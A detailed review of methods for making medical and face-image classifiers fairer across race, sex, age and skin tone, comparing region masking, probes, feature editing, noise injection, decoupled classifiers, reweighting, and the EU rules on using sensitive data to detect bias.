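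Watson gives every face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with a cut-off at 0.5:

| | Constant shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Lightened dark-skinned women whose score changed by at most 0.1 | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darkened light-skinned women whose score changed by at most 0.1 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Dark-skinned women classified correctly only after lightening | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| Light-skinned women misclassified only after darkening | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

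Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, but the figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Watson originally misclassified about 37 of the 212 dark-skinned women, so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of its errors. Even if lightening caused no new errors, though, nine corrections would raise accuracy only from 82.5% to about 87%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

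The researchers next considered whether hair explained Watson's errors. In these portraits, 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women, and Watson was less accurate for short-haired women in both groups. The researchers therefore trained other classifiers on CelebA faces cropped to exclude the hair, which is a form of region removal. One was correct for 82.5% of dark-skinned women and 97.6% of light-skinned women, and another for 66.3% and 80.6%. Because these classifiers were different from Watson, the results don't show how much hair contributed to Watson's errors, but they do show that a gap of about 15 points can occur without any information about hair.

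To find out which features did matter, Muthukumar and colleagues searched each portrait for the smallest part that alone produced the same classification. For women, this was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that classifiers trained on celebrities learn to associate women with make-up and with the cheekbones and lips typical of women of European descent. This explanation is plausible but less well tested than the result on skin colour. It is based on a simpler network that the researchers trained themselves, and they did not alter lips or cheeks to see whether the errors changed.

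They had hoped to get equal accuracy by building a classifier that does not use skin type, but found that accurate classifiers already made little use of it. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a classifier is fair if it does not use a trait.

### Whether X-ray classifiers use race

Race is much harder to change in a chest X-ray without changing anything else, because researchers do not fully know which image features reveal it. Instead, they have mostly trained a new final layer to predict race from the networks' internal features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient to show that the classifier uses race.

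Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Disease depends only on their sum and race only on their difference. A new final layer can predict race perfectly by subtracting one from the other, even though the disease prediction does not depend on the difference.

Glocker and colleagues applied the test to four networks, two of which had never seen an X-ray. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group on CheXpert:

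| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned race as a shortcut to disease, yet a probe predicted race from its features about as well as from the disease classifiers' features. Probe results are therefore hard to interpret without such baselines.

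Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race became much easier to predict from the network's features, but disease detection stayed about the same. The features that best separated sick from healthy patients varied largely independently of those that separated racial groups. For the network trained only on disease, plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, though statistical tests found some differences in the outputs between racial groups. The researchers found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but caution that their methods could miss a weak effect.

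They then asked whether unequal error rates came from the classifier or from the composition of the test set. Among CheXpert scans that showed a problem, the network wrongly labeled 23% of those from Black patients and 20% of those from White patients as "no finding". When the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, both figures were 20%. But the network detected pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in 71% of affected scans from Black patients and 77% of those from White patients before resampling, and in 72% and 78% after, so differences in age or disease rates don't explain that gap.

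### Encoding and fairness at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by comparing 3,456 networks they trained on MIMIC-CXR with different settings and several methods for reducing bias. They measured how well each network's features predicted age, race and sex. Their approach follows *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), which checks whether networks that encode a protected trait more strongly also have larger fairness gaps.

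Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use these traits as shortcuts. A correlation across networks doesn't prove this, since a training setting could affect both encoding and fairness. However, methods that removed information about the trait from the features also narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC, which is stronger evidence.

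The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Glocker and colleagues found a visible pattern for age, which had some of the strongest correlations in the later study. Both studies also suggest that race matters in classifying effusion. The evidence that classifiers use race for every diagnosis is weaker.

Networks that were fair at one hospital were often not fair at others. Yang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait. In five, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on X-rays from elsewhere, and in three more, they had only a weak tendency to be fairer elsewhere. For example, a network trained on CheXpert misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost equal rates. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

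A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and trait. Picking the network whose features revealed least about the trait led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. This supports the aim behind region removal, but the successful methods changed the network's features without removing any part of the image.

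### Ranking and cut-offs

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding, use and unequal performance within the same networks. The researchers took features from general-purpose networks and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a trait. If one feature averages 2 for women and 4 for men, for example, the subtraction makes the averages equal. The researchers then trained a new disease classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUC fell.

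| | AUC for reading the characteristic | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The characteristics that were easiest to read contributed least to the diagnosis. Removing race only narrowed the gap in disease AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079. These results concern linear use only. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still read sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

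AUC can also fail to show that a classifier uses a protected trait. If a classifier added 0.1 to the disease score of every Black patient, each group's AUC would stay the same because the ranking within each group would not change. But more Black patients would cross the cut-off for a positive diagnosis.

Error rates at the cut-off often differ between groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with one cut-off for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier had a statistically significant race difference in AUC. But false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6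 at the second.

Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier raised false alarms less often for Hispanic patients than for White patients (13% of X-rays versus 28%), but it also detected a smaller share of the true cases among Hispanic patients (50% versus 70%). The AUCs were similar, but the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences in ranking.

Lotfinia and colleagues added a trained final layer to a network with random, untrained weights and found race differences of about the same size. The differences therefore do not require a network that has learned to recognise race. They could still involve race, since Glocker and colleagues showed that random features retain some information about it.

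Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured errors at the cut-off before and after removing the linear traces of age, race and sex. With features from the network BiomedCLIP, the share of sick patients wrongly called healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for people under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80 before removal, and 5.4 points higher afterwards. With another network, RAD-DINO, this gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP and from 10.6 to 9.6 with RAD-DINO, but the BiomedCLIP reduction was statistically uncertain.

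Removing a trait's linear traces can therefore reduce unequal errors even if the trait remains detectable. A flexible probe could still predict sex from the altered RAD-DINO features with an AUC of 0.994. The results come from only three training runs. Askari and Golnari also included the test patients when they calculated what to remove, which a hospital could not do for future patients.

### When hiding a trait causes harm

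Some traits change what a disease looks like, so a classifier may need to know the trait to be accurate. In an invented example, a redness score from 0 to 1 indicates whether a patient has a skin disease. Light-skinned patients have the disease if and only if their score is above 0.6. For dark-skinned patients the threshold is 0.3, because redness is less visible on dark skin. With 100 patients in each group and scores spread evenly across the range, 40 light-skinned and 70 dark-skinned patients are ill.

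A mask hides all signs of skin colour, so the classifier has only the redness score and must use one cut-off for everyone:

| Cut-off | Healthy light-skinned patients called ill | Ill dark-skinned patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 of 60 | 30 of 70 |
| 0.45 | 15 of 60 | 15 of 70 |
| 0.3 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 70 |

Every cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6 produces 30 mistakes, and moving it only changes which patients are misclassified. If the training data contained 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients, a cut-off of 0.6 would cause 30 mistakes and one of 0.3 would cause 270, so training would push the cut-off towards 0.6. A classifier that could see skin colour could use 0.6 for light-skinned patients and 0.3 for dark-skinned patients, and make no mistakes.

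The mask in this example leaves no information about which group a patient belongs to. Redness has the same distribution in both groups, so no probe could do better than guessing. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier labels 40 patients in each group as ill, so the demographic parity gap is zero, but it still misses 43% of the dark-skinned patients who are ill.

Clinical evidence supports the direction of the disparity in the example, but not its numbers. Attia and Mukherjee note that redness is a main visual sign of early pressure injuries, infections and burns. They also cite findings that doctors underdiagnose inflammatory diseases such as atopic dermatitis on darker skin, or rate them as milder, because the redness is harder to see. A classifier that measures only redness would probably make the same error.

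The objection applies to some tasks more than others. Gender does not change what blond hair looks like, so a hair-colour classifier doesn't need information about gender in the same way. Leaving skin colour visible also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier trained on few dark-skinned patients may never learn the lower boundary. Yang and colleagues suggest that where a trait really affects a disease, as sex does for breast cancer, a classifier should rely on it in proportion to that effect.

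They also found that, in the "no finding" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration. The same estimated risk could then mean different actual risks for, say, younger and older patients.

### Testing a claim of successful removal

Since a trait can be hidden without making a classifier fair, and a classifier can become fairer while the trait stays readable, a claim of successful removal needs several checks:

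| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Train a new probe on the masked pictures | Traces of the trait in the remaining pixels or the mask's shape |
| Repeat everything with random masks of equal size | Effects of hiding any part of the picture, whatever it shows |
| Change the trait in the whole picture | Decisions that still depend on the trait through visible features |
| Report each group's errors on external data | Unequal treatment from any cause, and fairness that does not transfer |

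Developers should report the new probe's result alongside that of a probe used on whole images. A low score doesn't prove that the trait is gone, because a better probe might still detect it.

Comparison with random masks shows how much of a change is due to the choice of region. If hiding the skin lowers a probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 and random masks lower it to 0.82, only 0.02 of the 0.10 drop is due to hiding the skin in particular. The comparison matters for fairness gaps too, since a classifier that does worse for everyone can have a smaller gap. Sutariya and Petersen did not include random masks. On CheXpert, their lung mask lowered the AUC for disease almost as much as the AUC for race, so it may have removed useful detail of every kind.

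To test whether a classifier depends on the trait, a developer can alter the trait in the original picture and run the complete system, including the program that draws the mask, on both versions. The change has to include the trait's effects on the target region, because the mask would cover a change made only to the hidden region. Suppose the same inflammation scores 0.7 on light skin and 0.4 on dark skin, and the classifier's cut-off for "ill" is 0.6. A realistic change from light to dark skin would flip the decision from "ill" to "healthy" and expose the problem. Repainting only the surrounding skin, as in CAMEO's swap test, would leave the score at 0.7 and the decision unchanged.

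The result also depends on what the developer changes. Muthukumar and colleagues altered skin brightness but not facial structure, so their test could detect reliance on skin colour but not on other features correlated with ancestry.

Only comparing errors between groups would reliably reveal the problem with the redness classifier, because no probe could detect the trait in its masked pictures. Developers should report false positives and false negatives for each group at the cut-off doctors will use, because AUC can hide differences there. They should also report results from more than one hospital. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 7.8 to 6.8 points on CheXpert but rose from 3.3 to 3.5 on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train the network.

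Pooling patients from different hospitals can create differences between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant race differences in AUC in 40 of their 117 classifiers when they combined patients from all hospitals, but in none when they looked separately at the two hospitals that recorded race. Repeated X-rays of the same patient can also produce false results. When the researchers shuffled race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, 52% of the differences in false positive rates were still significant under a test that treated every X-ray as independent. Resampling whole patients reduced this to about 5%, the share expected by chance.

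## Alternatives to removing regions

If information about a protected trait is spread across an image, a developer can try to remove it by altering the entire image or the numbers a network computes from it. Alternatively, the developer can keep that information and use it to find and correct differences in error rates between groups.

Removing every cue to the trait would not help the redness classifier in the earlier example, which makes mistakes because it has no information about skin colour. Using the trait could prevent these mistakes, but it would require collecting sensitive data.

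### A patch that confuses a gender classifier

*BriarPatches* (Gritsenko, D'Amour and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for the people in the pictures instead of for developers. Before uploading a photograph, a user pastes a small round pattern onto it at a random position and angle. The pattern disrupts the output of one particular network and isn't meant to cover the visible signs of gender. The network gives every picture 6,012 scores for labels such as "man", "woman" and "athlete", and a company might use some of these scores to look for athletes.

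The researchers adjusted the pattern to lower

‖average scores of men − average scores of women‖² + λ × average of ‖original scores − patched scores‖²

The first term brings the two groups' averages together, and the second keeps the scores close to their original values so they stay useful. A smaller λ gives a stronger patch. As with TADeT, equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions.

The patch made the network's own "man" and "woman" scores useless for telling men from women, with an AUC of about 0.5. But a new classifier trained on the patched scores could still partly recover gender, even when λ was close to zero. At the strong settings, the patch lowered the AUC for gender by about 0.16 and the average precision for "athlete" by about 0.27. Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the scores rank athletes above other people.

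If women were the only people using a strong patch, the company could detect it from the conspicuous change in scores, and the patch itself would reveal their gender.

### Editing whole chest X-rays

*Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) describes a system that redraws the entire X-ray. An encoder turns the image into a grid of features, and a decoder rebuilds the image with a different value for the patient's sex or age group. An edit strength of 0 keeps the original value, 1 swaps it for the opposite, and 0.5 is meant to be neutral. The researchers replaced the convolutional encoder of an earlier system with a small vision transformer and tested the new system on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays.

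A separate network, the "AI judge", tried to recognise the patient's sex and whether the patient was 60 or older. The table gives its AUC:

| Edit strength | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.071 |

Even at the neutral setting, the judge did much better than guessing. At full strength, its AUC for sex was close to zero, meaning it ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would give an AUC of 0.984. Solomon and colleagues recognise that these pictures contain the opposite cues, but elsewhere they describe the leakage as almost completely suppressed.

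The change is also abrupt. In one example, the judge's estimated probability that the patient was male stayed above 99% up to an edit strength of 0.4, then fell to about 20% and, at higher strengths, to about 1%. The edit seems to switch this picture from one sex to the other without making it neutral.

Solomon and colleagues give one diagnostic result per trait, apparently for the neutral setting, so it is unclear how diagnosis changes with edit strength. Averaged over 15 findings, a classifier trained on original pictures had an AUC of 0.802. With neutralised pictures, the AUC was 0.776 for sex and 0.762 for age. The next table compares the groups, using the median over the findings:

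| Training pictures | Worst-served sex | Gap between sexes | Worst-served age group | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 0.031 | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| Balanced between groups | 0.749 | 0.030 | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| Neutralised | 0.746 | 0.026 | 0.698 | 0.053 |

Neutralising the X-rays slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes but not the gap between age groups, and the worst-served group did worse for both traits. Balancing the training data gave similar gaps without redrawing any X-rays.

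The evidence that a transformer works better than a convolutional encoder is weak. When the researchers retrained the convolutional version, it barely changed the pictures, and the judge still recognised sex with an AUC of 0.996. The diagnostic classifier trained on those pictures was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.493. A classifier trained on nearly unchanged X-rays should diagnose about as well as one trained on the originals, so something probably went wrong in that run. The earlier system's developers had reported an AUC of about 0.805.

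### Separating the trait inside a network

*Fair-VPT* (Park and Byun, 2024) leaves the image unchanged and tries to separate the trait from the target inside a pretrained vision transformer. It adds 50 learned vectors, called prompts, to the sequence of image patches, half of them "target prompts" and half "cleaner prompts". The class token passes through the network once with all the prompts, to predict the target, and once with the target prompts hidden, to predict the trait. Another loss pushes the two resulting versions of the token apart. The cleaner prompts are supposed to absorb the trait information, and the researchers drop them before training the final classifier.

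But the prompts are the same for every image, so a cleaner prompt cannot contain a particular person's gender. It can only change how the network processes the image patches, and dropping the prompt does not remove any of them.

Fair-VPT nevertheless made error rates less unequal. On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the trait, the equalised odds gap was 12.0 points, compared with 32.1 for ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.6%. Among people labelled attractive, the share classified correctly rose from 53% to 67% for men but fell from 89% to 79% for women, so the gap narrowed partly because more women were misclassified. The main paper does not report a probe for leakage.

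FairNVT, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds noise to the part of the network that is meant to contain the trait. Two sets of small trainable layers each turn the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The network learns to predict the target from one, the task embedding, and the trait from the other, the trait embedding, while extra losses penalise overlap between the two. The software limits the magnitude of the trait embedding to a maximum C and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5C to each number. The final classifier receives both the task embedding and the noisy trait embedding. During training, a fairness loss also penalises the demographic parity gap.

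Tang and colleagues compared FairNVT with four other methods, including FairViT, which learns one set of multipliers for everyone's attention outputs. FSCL trains a network by comparing pairs of pictures, and FairNet applies a correction when a detector finds signs of bias. Each cell gives the demographic parity gap and then the equalised odds gap, in percentage points:

| | Smiling (trait: gender) | Big nose (trait: age) | Wavy hair (trait: gender) | Gender (trait: age) |
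|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 16.4 / 5.2 | 30.8 / 22.0 | 37.8 / 27.6 | 19.5 / 3.1 |
| FSCL | 15.5 / 1.8 | 17.7 / 11.5 | 31.5 / 16.1 | 19.2 / 1.1 |
| FairViT | 15.7 / 1.9 | 24.5 / 16.7 | 37.1 / 19.6 | 20.0 / 4.5 |
| Fair-VPT | 13.6 / 2.1 | 16.1 / 11.0 | 37.2 / 24.9 | 20.3 / 5.9 |
| FairNet | 13.9 / 1.9 | 21.0 / 15.2 | 30.2 / 17.1 | 18.6 / 2.9 |
| FairNVT | 9.1 / 2.5 | 22.9 / 11.1 | 30.4 / 17.1 | 18.2 / 0.9 |

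The first three tasks use CelebA and the last uses UTKFace, another face dataset. FairNVT had the smallest parity gap on two tasks but the smallest equalised odds gap only on UTKFace. Its accuracy was 93.1% for smiling and 87.8% for wavy hair, compared with 89.6% and 84.4% for the untreated network. The table uses the version of each method that was most accurate on validation data, so some methods may have had fairer versions. The Fair-VPT figures come from Tang and colleagues' implementation, because no official code was available.

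### Why a failed probe proves little

FairNVT's leakage results look impressive at first. Tang and colleagues trained probes, which they call attackers, to guess gender from different parts of the network in the smiling task:

| What the attacker received | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Trait embedding without noise | 99.0% |
| Trait embedding with noise | 51.7% |
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Task embedding and noisy trait embedding | 52.1% |
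| The same, with noise averaged over 5 draws | 63.6% |
| The same, with noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.5% |

(The paper's text gives about 80% for the task embedding, not 68.3%.)

The classifier receives the combination in the fourth row, which contains the whole task embedding. An attacker could therefore ignore the noisy half and be right 68.3% of the time. The 52.1% result, which is close to guessing, shows that the attacker failed to learn to do this, not that the information had been removed. Always answering "woman" would also have done better, because about 57% of the people in CelebA are women. Attackers with three and ten hidden layers reached only 52.2% and 52.4%, so a larger attacker is not necessarily better.

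The classifier's predictions confirm that information remained. The attacker's accuracy, averaged over men and women, was 51.7%. If no attacker could do better, the bound from information theory would limit the demographic parity gap to 3.4 points, but the actual gap was 9.1 points.

Averaging reduces the noise because its mean is zero. If the embedding is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a guess based on the sign of one noisy value is right 58% of the time. Averaging 50 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, and the guess is then right 92% of the time. An attacker would need the embeddings from repeated runs on the same picture, so the risk is greater for a company that shares embeddings than for one that releases only a single decision.

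Results for the other methods also depend on the probe. BriarPatch defeated the original gender scores but not a retrained classifier, and the X-ray judge was almost always wrong about the patient's sex, even though the images still revealed it. Ruling out better probes requires a mathematical guarantee, such as one obtained by adding enough noise to limit what any attacker can infer. FairNVT adds noise only to the trait embedding, leaving the task embedding without this protection.

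Tang and colleagues also tested whether the noise made the predictions fairer. Without noise or the fairness loss, the parity gap was 14.1 points. Adding noise and the loss that separates the embeddings reduced the attacker's accuracy at identifying gender from 98.9% to 52.9%, but the parity gap was 14.5 points. The fairness loss alone reduced the gap to 8.6 points but left the attacker's accuracy at 98.9%. The improvement in parity therefore came from penalising the gap directly. However, the fairness loss alone raised the equalised odds gap from 3.8 to 4.4, while the complete method lowered it to 2.5. These figures come from single training runs.

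### Separate classifiers for each group

Unlike removing regions, fairness through awareness assumes that a system may need the protected trait to treat people well. Decoupled classifiers use the trait most directly. Developers train a separate classifier for each group and use the person's group to choose between them.

In the redness example, separate cut-offs of 0.6 for light skin and 0.3 for dark skin would prevent all 30 mistakes. A redness score of 0.4 indicates illness in a patient with dark skin but not in one with light skin, so it makes sense to diagnose them differently, though some people object that patients with the same score should get the same diagnosis.

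The system has to know each patient's group, and it can get the group wrong. Suppose it assigns 10 of the 100 patients in each group to the wrong classifier. About 3 of the 10 misassigned dark-skinned patients have scores between 0.3 and 0.6, so the system would miss their illness. About 3 of the misassigned light-skinned patients would get a false alarm. These 6 mistakes are still far fewer than 30, but knowing a real trait might improve the diagnosis much less than in this example.

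Splitting the data also leaves less for each classifier. With 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients, the classifier for dark-skinned patients would train on only 100 pictures. Shah and colleagues' separate classifiers also had little training data. A developer can reduce this problem by using most of the same network for both groups and giving each group only its own last layer or its own cut-offs, as in Hardt and colleagues' method. Because skin colour is continuous, two people with almost the same tone could still get different classifiers if a group boundary fell between them.

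### Giving rare skin tones more weight

Paxton and colleagues avoid such boundaries by using skin tone only to decide how much each training picture counts. Their software masks out the lesion and any hair, calculates the ITA of every remaining skin pixel, and summarises the values as a histogram. It then measures how far this histogram is from the typical one in the training data. Pictures at rare distances get more weight:

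weight = 1 − (density − lowest density) / (highest density − lowest density)

Density here means how common a distance is. If the densities range from 0 to 10, a picture with a density of 2 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with a density of 9 gets 0.1. Pictures at the most common distance get a weight of zero, so they would not influence training. Distance also has no direction, so unusually light and unusually dark skin can get the same weight.

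The researchers tested 11 ways of measuring distance with three networks on HAM10000. They divided the test pictures into bins and calculated the correlation between a bin's accuracy and its number of training pictures. A correlation near zero would mean that diagnoses are as accurate for people with rare skin tones as for people with common ones.

Paxton and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that the method consistently reduces this correlation. The correlation moved closer to zero with 7 of the 11 distance measures for ResNet50, 5 for the vision transformer and 2 for MobileNetV2. It moved further from zero in 18 of the 33 combinations of network and measure. One measure, fidelity similarity, brought it closer to zero for all three networks, although barely for MobileNetV2 (from −0.152 to −0.150). Someone choosing the best of 11 measures after seeing the results should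 expect some success by chance.

The test set included only four pictures of the darkest skin type, so each picture accounted for 25 points of that group's accuracy. The publishers of HAM10000 had also adjusted the brightness and colour of the pictures, which may have distorted the measured skin tones.

Giving a group's images more weight in training cannot correct wrong diagnoses in the data. If doctors have missed disease in dark-skinned patients, it would also give those errors more weight. Ceccon and colleagues removed members of disadvantaged groups from training sets, or changed some of their positive labels to negative, and then measured errors on unaltered test data. Their seven datasets included chest X-rays and photographs of skin diseases. They found that underrepresentation mattered less than researchers commonly assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could be far more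 harmful.

### Labels, privacy and audits

These methods use the trait at different stages:

| Method | Trait information in training | Trait needed for each prediction | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn region mask | None | No | Exactly which pixels are hidden |
| BriarPatch | Gender labels | No | The patch and the patched scores |
| X-ray neutraliser | Sex and age labels | Not at strength 0.5 | Original and edited pictures side by side |
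| Fair-VPT and FairNVT | Trait labels | No | Outputs and internal features |
| Decoupled classifiers | Group labels | Yes | Each group's classifier separately |
| Continuous reweighting | Skin tone measured from the picture | No | The weight of each training picture |

Even when a method doesn't use the trait, evaluators need to know it to compare errors between groups. A hospital that refuses to record race for privacy reasons may be unable to detect racial differences in its diagnoses. Measuring skin tone from pictures avoids asking patients, but it still creates a sensitive record and can be inaccurate.

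FairNVT poses another problem for audits because it draws new noise each time it runs. Repeating the smiling task with the same network barely changed the overall accuracy and gaps, but a person close to the cut-off could get a different answer on a second run.

### What EU law allows

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the European Union's rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. It amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

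The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process "special categories" of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission previously covered only those developers. The amendment extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

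They must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
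- Its records explain why it needed this data.

Special categories include racial or ethnic origin and health data, but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary data protection rules. The extension does not require anyone to test for bias. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the records to an outside auditor.

Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, and it requires the data to be deleted afterwards. It would probably not be a sufficient legal basis for a decoupled classifier that uses every patient's race, so a hospital would need another one.

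The regulation justifies the exception by describing protection from discrimination as a substantial public interest. The EU's data protection authorities had accepted the extension in principle but, according to the National Law Review, recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

### When removing regions still makes sense

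If a developer can outline an artefact that is not part of the disease, such as a ruler beside a mole or a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, covering it removes a possible shortcut with little risk to the diagnosis. Paxton and colleagues mask hair for a similar purpose, since dark hairs would otherwise distort the measured skin tone.

Removal also guarantees that the hidden pixels cannot affect the diagnosis, as long as the mask is the same for every picture. An auditor can verify this without training a probe, and it remains true if the hospital later replaces the classifier. BriarPatch and FairNVT offer no such guarantee, because their results depend on the network and the attacker.

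Finally, a hand-drawn mask requires no information about the patient's race, sex or age, in training or in use. A clinic that cannot collect such data can still cover a ruler in its images, though it cannot check whether doing so made its diagnoses more equal across these groups.
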